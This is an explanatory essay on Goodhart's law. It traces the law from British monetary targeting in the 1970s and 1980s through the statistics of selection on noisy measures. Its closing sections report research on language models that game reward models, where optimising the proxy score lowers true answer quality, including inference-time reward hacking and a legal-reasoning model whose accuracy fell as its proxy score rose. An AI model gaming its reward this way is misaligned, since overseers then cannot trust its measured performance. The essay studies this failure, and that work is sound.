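# Goodhart's Law: Four Ways Proxy Measures Fail, and Whether Physical Danger Limits the Damage

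## What Goodhart's law says and where it came from

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control something. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, proposed it in 1975, half as a joke, after watching British monetary policy go wrong. People now apply it to exam results, crime figures, bonuses and hospital waiting lists, mostly in a later paraphrase: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In each case, someone relies on a measure that usually tracks what they care about, and relying on it weakens that relationship. How much it weakens varies a great deal. One plausible guess is that it weakens less where a bad measure gets people injured or killed, because somebody is likely to notice.

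### The basic terms

Take a diner who picks restaurants by their online ratings. The diner wants a good dinner, and that is the **goal**, G. Nobody can taste dinner in advance, so the diner goes by the stars, which are the **proxy**, M. The difference between the two is the **discrepancy**, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), so that

M = G + ξ

If the food deserves 4.0 stars and the site shows 4.6, then ξ is 0.6. The extra 0.6 might come from a nice view, a run of lenient reviewers or reviews by the owner's relatives. The rating can still be a decent guide to the restaurants in a town, as long as ξ is usually small.

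**Optimisation pressure** is how strongly people select options, or change what they do, to get a high M. Choosing the better-rated of two restaurants applies light pressure, while choosing the top-rated of three thousand applies heavy pressure. The pressure increases further when bookings depend on the stars and restaurants start giving out free desserts for five-star reviews. A **Goodhart effect** is any weakening of the link between the rating and the quality of the food that this pressure causes.

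In cases with several parties, the **regulator** is whoever sets the measure and acts on it, such as a diner, a manager or a government. The **agent** is whoever gains or loses by the measure, here the restaurant. The free dessert is an example of **gaming**, which means raising the proxy without advancing the goal.

### British money, 1970 to 1987

In the original case, the regulator was the British state, the goal was control over spending and prices, and the proxy was the quantity of money.

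This was a fairly new idea in Britain. In 1959 the Radcliffe Committee, an official inquiry, had treated interest rates as the centre of monetary policy and the money supply as incidental. The Bank of England's *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* (1978), a lecture by its Governor, Gordon Richardson, explains what changed. Economists drawing on Keynes and Milton Friedman had argued that the amount of money people want to hold depends in a stable way on their incomes and on interest rates, and in the late 1960s the data seemed to support this. Inflation then made interest rates hard to interpret. A rate of 10 per cent is high if people expect stable prices but low if they expect prices to rise by 12 per cent. Because nobody can observe what people expect, the money supply looked like a safer guide.

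*The importance of money*, a 1970 Bank research paper by Goodhart and Crockett, gives two explanations of why money might predict spending. On the monetarist account, people with more money than they need are as likely to spend the excess on goods as on bonds, so extra money raises spending directly. On the Keynesian account, they buy other financial assets first, which pushes interest rates down, and spending responds only to the rates. If many assets can stand in for money, the effect on spending is small. Much therefore depended on how close the substitutes for money were, and this is where the policy later failed.

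Until 1971 the authorities limited credit with ceilings on bank lending, while the big clearing banks ran a cartel that fixed their interest rates. In September of that year, a reform called Competition and Credit Control abolished both and left the Bank to restrain money growth mainly through interest rates. The Treasury was nervous about giving up the ceilings. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, recalls that the Bank reassured it by citing the 1970 equations, in which imposing ceilings had no significant effect on M3, a broad measure of money made up of cash and bank deposits. The Bank reasoned that removing them should therefore not matter either.

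The statistics were sound, but the cartel had kept the gap between lending and deposit rates constant throughout the period they covered. Nobody could have learned from the data what would happen if the gap changed.

The gap between loan and deposit rates narrowed almost at once, as banks competing for market share raised deposit rates and kept loans cheap. Most companies had both money on deposit and an unused overdraft, and the narrower gap meant it cost them less to pay bills from the overdraft and leave the deposit alone. At times in 1972 and 1973, deposit rates rose above loan rates, so a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money with another. This practice, which bankers called "round-tripping", adds to M3 without anybody buying anything. According to the Bank of England, M3 grew by about 26 per cent a year in the two years to September 1973, while M1,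 the narrow measure of cash and current accounts, grew by about 10 per cent. The historian Duncan Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, calls the Bank's equations "spectacularly wrong in 1972".

Goodhart had partly foreseen this. In an internal paper of February 1971, he urged the Bank to concentrate on M1, because M3 would be misleading after such a change in the banking system. The suggestion reached the Treasury in a much weaker form, and nothing came of it. M1 then stayed close to the path the earlier equations implied.

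Goodhart still thinks that much of the M3 surge meant little for the real economy, but this is disputed. There was also a real boom, and inflation later peaked at over 25 per cent, which monetarists blamed on the earlier growth of money. On their reading, the rise in M3 was a good warning. But the equation connecting M3 to incomes and interest rates clearly failed, and that was the regularity the Bank had relied on.

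In November 1973 the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, wanted to slow money growth without raising interest rates again. Within days Goodhart devised a scheme to penalise banks that bid for extra interest-bearing deposits. It was officially the supplementary special deposits scheme, but everyone called it the corset, after a colleague's joke about an external constraint that hides internal flab. The Bank of England imposed it three times between December 1973 and June 1980. In the last and longest period, a bank's interest-bearing deposits could grow by 4 per cent up to the autumn of 1978 and by 1 per cent a month after that. A bank that exceeded the limit had to deposit money with the Bank of England at no interest, equal to 5 per cent of the first slice of the excess, 25 per cent of the next and 50 per cent of the rest.

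By then Britain also had published targets, first for M3 in July 1976 and then for sterling M3, which leaves out deposits in foreign currency. Officials picked these aggregates without having a reliable equation for them. Hotson, who was a junior economist at the Bank, reports in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010) that colleagues looked in 1977 for a simple equation for M3 and could not find one. In Hotson's view the targets were "a conceit intended to shackle the state's spending bureaucracies".

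Banks and borrowers got round the corset fairly easily. Normally, when a company wants to borrow £1 million, its bank makes a loan and funds it by taking in deposits, which raises sterling M3. Under the corset, the company could instead issue a bill, a short-term IOU guaranteed by the bank. An investor who might otherwise have held a bank deposit bought the bill, which was almost as safe and as easy to turn into cash but didn't count as a deposit. The Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, a 1982 review, puts the stock of such bills outside the banks at £150 million in early 1978 and nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980. Banks that expected the corset to return also built up deposits beforehand, to start from a higher base. And once the government had abolished exchange controls in October 1979, business could move offshore.

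The Bank of England argued that counting the bills as money would not have helped, even though the figures were well known and easy to include, because borrowers would have moved to channels that were harder to see. It doubted that any definition of money could keep people from developing close substitutes.

Recorded growth in sterling M3 jumped after the corset ended in June 1980, which shows how much growth the corset had hidden. The target was 7 to 11 per cent a year, and from February to June the recorded rate was barely above that range, according to the Bank of England's *Economic commentary* of September 1980. Sterling M3 then grew by 5 per cent in the month to mid-July and by roughly another 3 per cent in August. Growth slowed to 0.6 per cent in September and picked up to about 2 per cent in each of the next two months. From February to mid-November, sterling M3 grew at an annual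 rate of 24 per cent, according to the Bank's *Economic commentary* of December 1980.

Some of this was old lending coming back onto the banks' books. In a written answer in Hansard (1980), the record of Parliament, the Treasury minister Nigel Lawson gave an annual rate of 23.4 per cent for the seven months to September and put the underlying rate at around 19 per cent, so the returning loans did not explain most of the overshoot. Yet output was falling sharply, unemployment was at its highest since the war, short-term interest rates had reached records and inflation was slowing. Anyone looking at sterling M3 alone would have concluded that money was far too loose, but the government cut interest rates in July and again in November.

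The relationship never again became reliable enough to guide policy. According to Hotson, deregulation and the return of business to the banks also disrupted the Bank's newer forecasting models. In a 1984 lecture, *Some aspects of UK monetary policy*, the Governor of the Bank of England called the link between money and national income variable and uncertain. The Spectator (1986) reported that he was asking whether to give up monetary targets altogether. The government stopped publishing the targets in 1987.

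### Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's

Goodhart coined the law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Britain had not yet published a monetary target, and the great distortion of 1980 was five years away, so he was drawing on the failure of 1972 and 1973 and similar failures abroad. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, he says that many relationships between money and incomes had broken down by 1975, and that he was struck by how often the worst breakdown involved the aggregate a country had chosen to control. He quotes a remark attributed to Gerald Bouey, Governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

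He also calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, unlike the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's more developed argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes. His modesty seems right, because the British evidence fits two explanations equally well. M3 became unreliable while M1 stayed reliable, which could be because officials were trying to control M3. But M3 also included the large deposits that banks had just become free to bid for, and M1 mostly did not, so M3 would probably have become unreliable after 1971 even without official control.

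The best-known version came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997). In *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the audit of British universities that built on earlier work by Keith Hoskin, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper second-class degree, which becomes less informative about a particular student the more everyone expects to get one.

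Strathern's sentence is better written than Goodhart's, but it makes a bigger claim. Goodhart described a regularity between two things, such as M3 and spending, that tends to collapse when one of them is put under pressure. Strathern mentions only the measure, so her sentence doesn't address whether it was a proxy for something else. She also drops Goodhart's hedge by replacing "will tend to collapse" with "ceases". Read literally, her version applies to every target, even one set on the goal itself. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects to this change from "statistical regularity" to "measure" and argues that Goodhart's point was about proxies for things that cannot be observed directly, so it doesn't apply to a target set on the goal itself. This reading of the 1975 sentence is hard to fault. Strathern's wording does suit places like universities, where the people being measured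 can see the measure and respond to it. There it comes close to Campbell's law, a social scientist's warning that indicators used for decisions attract corruption.

### Four ways to fail, and two kinds of pressure

Neither sentence explains how the link breaks. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed in an online post that there are at least four different mechanisms, and illustrated each of them with height and skill at basketball:

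- **Regressional:** height does help, but a random seven-footer will probably play worse than the best player, who may be only 6'3", because choosing purely on height ignores everything else that makes a player good.
- **Extremal:** the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk, so at that height the usual link between being tall and playing well had gone.
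- **Causal:** someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball, which improves their game and leaves their height where it was (here height is the goal and skill the proxy).
- **Adversarial:** hopeful players who know that teams want height lie about theirs.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant then put the four variants into mathematical form and subdivided some of them. They warn that the categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed, since nobody had stated the earlier versions formally.

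Their treatment depends on a distinction between selecting and intervening. In the simplest kind of selection, the regulator fixes a cut-off c and keeps only options with M ≥ c. A coach who takes everyone over 6'6" from a queue is selecting, which doesn't change anyone's height or skill. If the coach instead gives the existing team thick-soled shoes, that is an intervention, and it raises the players' measured height without improving their play.

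Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal failures. The causal failure requires an intervention, and it disappears if the regulator goes back to choosing among options as they stand. A coach who only selects players can rely on the correlation between height and playing well without knowing why tall people tend to play well, but a coach who intervenes has to know whether changing one will change the other. The distinction is less clear when other agents are involved, because one party's selection often gives another a reason to intervene. For example, people who learn that a coach uses a height cut-off start buying shoes with thick soles.

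British monetary policy involved almost no selection, since the Bank had only one economy to work with. The Bank intervened instead, and two different kinds of failure followed. The companies that went round-tripping in 1973 were taking a profit that the reform had opened up. They were not trying to affect M3, and nobody rewarded or punished them for its level, so that failure looks causal. Under the corset, each bank paid a penalty based on its own deposits, knew the formula, and arranged its business to stay under the limit, which makes that failure adversarial.

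## Regressional Goodhart: selecting on a measure also selects its errors

An employer gives thousands of applicants a test and wants to hire the most able. Each score is M = G + ξ, where G is the applicant's ability and ξ is everything else that affected the score, such as a lucky guess, a bad night's sleep or a question the applicant had already practised. Nobody cheats, and taking the test doesn't change anyone's ability. But a very high score usually takes both ability and luck, so an employer who picks the top scorers selects for luck as well as ability, and the scores overstate how able those people are. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, though some writers doubt that it should be called Goodhart's law, since nobody reacts to the measure.

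### How much of a high score to believe

Suppose G and ξ are independent, so able applicants are no luckier than others. Suppose also that both are normally distributed with mean zero, so a score of 0 is average. The employer wants to know E[G | M], the average ability of people who get a particular score M.

With normal variables this average is a fixed fraction of the score, β × M. To find the fraction, Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results*, works out the average of G × M in two ways. Since M = G + ξ, G × M is the same as G² + G × ξ. The average of G² is the variance of G, and the average of G × ξ is zero because ability and luck are unrelated, so the average of G × M is Var(G). But people with score M have an average ability of β × M, so the same average must also equal β times the average of M², which is β × (Var(G) + Var(ξ)). Setting the two equal gives

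E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

If ability and luck have equal variances, the fraction is one half. An applicant who scores 4 then has an expected ability of 2 and an expected luck of 2.

This is true even if the test is unbiased, meaning that an applicant who took it many times would average their true ability. An unbiased test is right on average for people of a given ability, but the employer has to estimate ability from a given score. Among applicants who score about 4, people of ability 2 who had a good day greatly outnumber people of ability 4 who had an ordinary one.

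The employer should still hire the top scorer. Everybody's score shrinks by the same fraction, so a 4 becomes a 2, a 3 becomes a 1.5, and the order stays the same. In a large field, the most able applicant is probably one of the many who scored a little lower, but the employer can't tell which one.

When some scores are noisier than others, the highest scores may not indicate the highest expected quality. Neyman imagines a government programme that tests two thousand health interventions whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. Half the trials have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half, with fewer patients, have errors with a standard deviation of 3. The expected quality is 50 per cent of the result in a large trial, but only 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent, in a small one. A result of 10 from a small trial implies a quality of 1, which is worse than the 1.5 implied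 by a result of 3 from a large trial. A director with money to promote ten interventions would take all ten from the small trials if choosing by raw results, but almost certainly all ten from the large trials after multiplying each result by the right percentage.

### Regression to the mean and the two curses

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. If the applicants who scored 4 take a new test, they will average about 2, because they keep their ability but not their luck. Those who scored −4 will average about −2, so a remedial class for the bottom scorers would appear to work even if it taught them nothing.

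The winner's curse is an example of regressional Goodhart in competitive bidding. When several builders estimate the cost of a job and the lowest bid wins, the winner has probably underestimated the cost and may well lose money. Researchers use the same name for what happens when they look only at statistically significant results. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) explains that this filter leads to overestimates of effect sizes, and that the problem is worse in studies with little power to detect a real effect.

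Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so the chosen option will be worth, on average, 0.85 less than its estimate. With thirty such options, the average shortfall is about 2.

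Expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, because the decision-maker then picks the best option more often. If the three true values lie one unit apart, the decision-maker does so 73 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. At three units apart, the figures are 98 per cent and 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. The original paper understated the disappointment at one unit apart as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation.

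Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse affects the estimate and that the decision itself may still be good. The error can still hurt a company that picks the right project and then borrows against the forecast. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) applies the same reasoning to slow checkout lanes and second dates that fall short of the first.

### Shrinking the estimate, or measuring again

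One remedy is to discount every estimate before comparing them. Smith and Winkler propose writing down in advance how good the options are likely to be and how large the errors are, updating on the estimates by Bayes' rule, and choosing the option with the highest updated value. With normally distributed variables, this gives the formula above. If the assumptions are right, the average disappointment is zero.

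The probability distributions assumed here can be hard to get. Ben-Haim (2025), in *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse*, accepts the result but asks, "where do you get these pdf's?" The choice of distributions affects the discount a good deal. Suppose an employer believes that ability has a variance of 4, when it really has a variance of 1, like the errors. The employer will keep 80 per cent of each score instead of 50, and so will expect 3.2 from an applicant who scores 4, when such applicants are worth 2 on average.

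The other remedy, which needs no such guess, is to give the top scorer a second test whose errors are independent of the first. Since the employer didn't select the applicant on the second score, it is an unbiased estimate of ability. Averaging the two scores also improves the overall judgement, because it halves the variance of the error. The fraction to keep then rises from one half to two thirds. An applicant who scores 4 and then 2 has an average of 3 and an expected ability of 2.

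The second score must be independent of the first, because an interviewer who has already seen the first score may well repeat its mistakes. If the employer retests ten people and hires whoever does best the second time, the second score has also been used for selection and must be discounted too.

The formula doesn't depend on whether a wrong choice hurts anybody, so if danger limits this kind of failure, it must do so by changing how people measure. Someone choosing a heart drug has much better reason to measure carefully than someone choosing a restaurant. They might pay for a larger trial, which lowers Var(ξ), or wait for a second one.

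### When harder selection stops helping

In the cases so far, a higher score has always meant a higher expected true value. That depends on how the errors are distributed, especially on how often very large ones occur.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work this out mathematically in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call an error ξ heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows, meaning that e^(tx) × P(ξ > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Normal errors are light-tailed. The paper is mainly about training language models on predicted human ratings, but an appendix covers plain selection with a rising cutoff for M.

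They prove two results for errors that are independent of the goal, under slightly stricter versions of the two conditions. With light-tailed errors, the average goal among the surviving options rises without limit as the cutoff rises. With heavy-tailed errors and a goal whose tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal among the survivors falls back to the average of the whole population. The selection then finds only large errors, and the regulator does no better than by choosing at random.

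The table compares two kinds of error when G is normal with a variance of 1. One error is also normal with a variance of 1. The other follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve with fatter tails, rescaled to the same variance. For each cutoff, the table lists the share of options that pass and their average true value.

| Cutoff for M | Normal error: share passing | Normal error: average G | Heavy-tailed error: share passing | Heavy-tailed error: average G |
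|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9% | 1.32 | 6.3% | 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.23% | 2.21 | 0.49% | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.001% | 3.15 | 0.11% | 0.56 |

At a cutoff of 2, the measures with normal and heavy-tailed error perform almost equally well, with the heavy-tailed one slightly better. Raising the cutoff to 6 more than doubles the average true value under normal error, but loses more than half of the earlier gain under heavy-tailed error. The number of options that pass doesn't fully explain this gap, since keeping the top 0.11 per cent under normal error would still give an average of about 2.4.

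The reason is how rare large errors are compared with moderate ones. When errors are normal, one above 6 is over a million times rarer than one above 3, so a total of 6 most likely comes from a goal of 3 and an error of 3. That combination is about 8,000 times as likely as a goal of 0 and an error of 6. When errors are heavy-tailed, one above 6 is only about seven times rarer than one above 3, and a goal of 0 with an error of 6 becomes the more likely combination, by a factor of between six and seven.

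The advice to hire the top scorer also fails with the heavy-tailed error, because an applicant who scores exactly 3 has an expected ability of about 1.5, while one who scores exactly 6 has an expected ability of only about 0.8. A simple precaution is to cap the measure, for instance by treating every score above 3 as a 3, since Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded measure rules out the collapse.

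Real errors often have heavy tails. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) used 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities to examine how far pairs of measurements of the same quantity disagreed, relative to their stated uncertainties. If the errors were normal and the uncertainties right, fewer than one pair in a million should disagree by more than five standard uncertainties. In medical research, about 2 per cent did. When laboratories measured the same sample or standard without knowing each other's results, 12 per cent did. Some of the medical disagreement must reflect real differences, since two trials of the same drug can enrol different kinds of patient. But those differences will mislead someone choosing a treatment for a particular group of patients just as much as a faulty instrument would.

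*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) derives a rough limit on how selective it is useful to be when the goal can only vary between 0 and 1 and the measure has a heavy-tailed error that follows a power law. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all the options, keeping a smaller share of the top-scoring options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That limit is about 48 per cent for a correlation of 0.9 and 14 per cent for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 per cent without going below the limit requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

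These alarming limits depend heavily on the goal having a ceiling. Once the goal is near its maximum, only a bigger error can raise the measure. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power-law tail too, though a thinner one than the error's, the harm in their example began only when selecting around the top one in four million. When the goal had the thicker tail, the measure stayed excellent however hard they selected. An extreme score may therefore be quite trustworthy in a field where a few options are vastly better than the rest.

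### Benign, weak and strong

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts the possible outcomes by what happens as the cutoff rises towards the highest value M can take. There is no Goodhart effect if M and G stay positively correlated above the cutoff and the average G there approaches its maximum. The effect is benign if the correlation fades to zero but average G still approaches its maximum. It is weak if average G stays below some level short of the maximum, however high the cutoff goes. It is strong if average G approaches its minimum.

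The normal column of the table shows a benign case. The correlation between measure and goal is 0.71 across all the options, but falls to 0.37 among those that score above 2 on the measure, 0.27 above 4, and 0.20 above 6. As the cutoff rises, the measure gets worse at distinguishing between the remaining options, but their average on the goal keeps improving. A falling correlation therefore doesn't mean that selection has stopped working.

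By the same definitions, the heavy-tailed column is weak, because the average goal falls back to zero but no lower. Kwa and colleagues call this same outcome catastrophic. Terms also vary between other related papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for any case where the measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top options, which can happen while the average goal is still well above its minimum.

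All this assumes that the errors are independent of the goal, and in practice they often aren't. A test might be too easy to show how good the best applicants are, or it might exaggerate the differences between people. For normal variables, Majka and El-Mhamdi show what changes. If c is the covariance between G and ξ, which is positive when better options tend to have larger errors in their favour, the formula becomes

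E[G | M] = M × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c)

Suppose the goal has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1, and their covariance is c. If c = 0, a score of 4 implies an expected true value of 3.2. If the test exaggerates differences, with c = 1, the same score implies about 2.9. If it understates them, with c = −1, the score needs no discount and the expected true value is 4. In all three cases, selecting for higher scores still improves the goal. For jointly normal variables, this holds as long as Var(G) + c is positive, meaning that the measure and the goal were positively correlated before selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees this.

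Other kinds of dependence can do much more damage. In their second example, the goal is never below 0 and averages 1, while the errors are heavy-tailed and the largest fall mostly on the worst options. Something like this could happen if the least promising treatments also got the smallest and sloppiest trials. As the cutoff rises, the average goal among the options that pass approaches 0, the worst possible value. In one version of the example, options that score above 100 have an average goal of about 0.0001. This is a strong Goodhart effect that involves no gaming. Oddly, a lighter tail on the errors makes the goal fall faster in this example, because an error of a given size then usually belongs to an even worse option.

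Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that stricter selection will keep improving the goal either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The measure is perfectly accurate for options whose true value is above 1 or below −1, and has a normally distributed error with a variance of 4 for everything in between. At a high cutoff, almost all the selected options are middling ones with large positive errors, because the exceptional ones have no error to lift their scores. Kwa and colleagues say the average true value of the selected options approaches 0 as the cutoff rises. The limit should be 1, because the selected options cluster at the top of the middle range, but the average still levels off. If the measure were equally noisy for every option, the average would rise without limit.

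Kwa and colleagues also have some evidence that dependence between error and quality matters in practice. They examined two reward models, programs that predict how highly people would rate a language model's answers, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. If errors were independent of quality, optimising harder should then have been safe. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in 2023 that optimising such scores too far made the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad, though they allow that better searches might still find heavy tails.

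Ordinary checks on a measure can miss this problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, so the measure looks equally accurate for good and bad options. The errors differ only in their tails, which are thickest for the worst options. As selection on that measure gets stronger, the average value of the goal among the selected options eventually falls without limit.

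Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from results like these that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and that a strong failure is plausibly the default. They are right about the breaking point when nobody knows how the errors are distributed, which is usually the case. But the mathematics does not support their claim about the default, because it shows only that strong failures are possible under particular kinds of dependence, not how common those kinds are. Even when nobody can predict the breaking point, people may be able to tell that they have passed it if they can observe the goal itself, which is easier when the goal is keeping patients alive than when it is finding the most capable applicant.

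## Extremal Goodhart: the link breaks at unusual values

In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, hard selection on a measure leads to cases unlike any in which somebody has checked it. A basketball coach who recruits Robert Wadlow for his height does badly, even after measuring him correctly, because Wadlow is far outside the range of heights over which taller people tend to play better. The coach's mistake is much worse than that of an employer who hires the top scorer and, as usually happens, gets someone a little less able than the score suggests.

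A strong correlation doesn't rule this out. Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, points out that very large values of a proxy are rare, so the goal can be low in those cases with little effect on the overall correlation. Adding Wadlow to a sample of millions of people would barely change the correlation between height and skill.

### A poor approximation or a different regime

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this failure can happen. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, people use a simplified version of the true relationship that fits well over the range they have observed. The true relationship is the same everywhere, but the simplification leaves out something that matters only outside that range. A common case is a straight line fitted to a gentle curve.

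Suppose s bags of fertiliser add 10s − 0.25s² sacks of grain to a field's yield, and a farmer has never used more than 4 bags. Over that range, the simpler formula 9s is accurate to within one sack. For 40 bags, it predicts a gain of 360 sacks, but the actual gain is zero. The actual gain peaks at 100 sacks with 20 bags.

The second route is a change of regime, where people have learned the correct relationship but a different one holds beyond some threshold. In the simplest case, G equals M plus one constant below the threshold and M plus another constant above it. Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples involving wind. In the first, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so a reading near the top of its scale can accompany much more damage than the lower readings would suggest. In the second, the wind itself behaves differently. Its speed depends on height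 in one way within the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, and in another way above it. An engineer who had worked out the right formula from masts on the ground would still get the wrong answer for a kite flying above that layer.

Better data can help with the first problem. The farmer's straight line is already off by one sack at 2 bags, so careful enough weighing would reveal the curve, though such small errors are hard to spot in practice. But measurements on one side of a threshold may give no indication of what happens on the other, however precise they are. Finding out takes either theory or testing beyond the threshold, and testing can be dangerous, as with very low blood-sugar targets in diabetes or drugs that push the brain's reward signals far beyond their usual range.

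### A shared budget

A proxy can also fail because increasing it uses up resources needed for something it doesn't measure. Suppose someone has 20 free hours a week. Each hour at the gym, x, adds 1 to their wellbeing and each hour with friends, y, adds 2, so the goal is G = x + 2y, and x + y cannot exceed 20. This person has always spent 10 hours with friends and between 1 and 4 at the gym. Because only the gym hours have varied, only they have seemed to make a difference, so the person adopts them as a proxy, M = x.

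| Gym hours, x (the proxy) | Hours with friends, y | Wellbeing, x + 2y (the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 22 |
| 6 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 11 | 9 | 29 |
| 18 | 2 | 22 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |

The first eight extra hours at the gym come out of idle time, and each adds 1 to wellbeing. After that, every extra hour at the gym still adds 1 but replaces an hour with friends, which takes away 2. At 18 hours, wellbeing is back to its starting level, and at 20 it is lower.

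Nobody could predict this from the early gains alone. Up to 10 hours, wellbeing rises by the same amount each time, and the proxy and the goal are perfectly correlated. The gains would look the same for somebody with unlimited time, who should never stop adding hours, or for somebody for whom an hour with friends is worth only half a point, who would gain by giving it up for the gym. If the person had started with no idle hours, wellbeing would have fallen from the first step. Even someone who knew that the proxy left out exactly one thing, and that the two competed for a fixed number of hours, couldn't work out when to stop without also knowing that number and what the missing thing was worth.

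*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in designing AI agents, suggests that the four forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimization pressure rises: regressional, causal, extremal and then adversarial. If so, a proxy may pass a test only because the test applied too little pressure to cause an extremal failure.

The person in the example could still find out in other ways. A diary of all 20 hours would show time with friends starting to shrink once gym time passed ten hours. Someone who tracked their wellbeing itself would notice the drop from 30 to 29 and go back, having lost only one point. This only works if the drop shows up quickly. If the person adds an hour a week and a drop in wellbeing takes five weeks to show, they will be spending 16 hours at the gym, with a wellbeing of 24, by the time they notice.

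*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general problem, in which many things matter, all of them draw on limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. It gives the exact conditions under which endlessly optimising any such proxy makes the overall result worse without limit. The gym example is milder because time with friends cannot fall below zero. The paper also shows that the person in charge can do better by revising the proxy along the way.

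### Measuring the rise and fall

Machine learning researchers have measured how results change across the whole range of pressure on a target. They can rerun an experiment with slightly more pressure each time, which nobody can do with a country's monetary policy.

The best-known experiments are in OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used language models of the GPT-3 generation, now long out of date. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in bulk, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and its scores counted as the goal. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels to serve as proxies.

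The researchers applied pressure partly through best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, in units called nats, or about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

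If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in the goal followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. At first the α term dominates and the goal rises. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting point at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. Reinforcement learning, which retrains the language model itself to score well, produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats by this method before the true objective started to decline.

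If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the goal would keep rising on average with the score, so such errors cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score length highly, and selecting hard for high scores will then favor answers that are far too long. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the shape of the curve and did not test it directly. Heavy-tailed errors could also make the goal fall.

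Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how common the pattern is. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids that a program crosses square by square, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. For each world they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the goal, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies of varying quality. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward dropped from its peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure depends on their choice of worlds and proxies, but it shows that a bad proxy often causes no fall.

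Their explanation is geometric, and the gym example is a two-dimensional version of it. On a graph with gym hours (x) on the horizontal axis and hours with friends (y) on the vertical axis, the possible weeks fill a region bounded by the line x + y = 20. The proxy increases fastest directly to the right, and the goal increases fastest at 63 degrees above that direction. Because this angle is less than 90 degrees, moving right inside the region also raises the goal. At the boundary, the path has to turn and follow the line down and to the right, which raises the proxy but lowers the goal. The simulated worlds have many more dimensions and many flat boundaries, and at each new boundary the path may turn in a direction that lowers the goal.

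More recent work confirms that the true reward need not rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-n and similar methods the true reward changes direction at most once, so it can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that is always wrong by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly and does no harm. An experiment on legal reasoning in *Better Call Reward* (2026) showed no sign of an initial gain. Accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the proxy kept rising.

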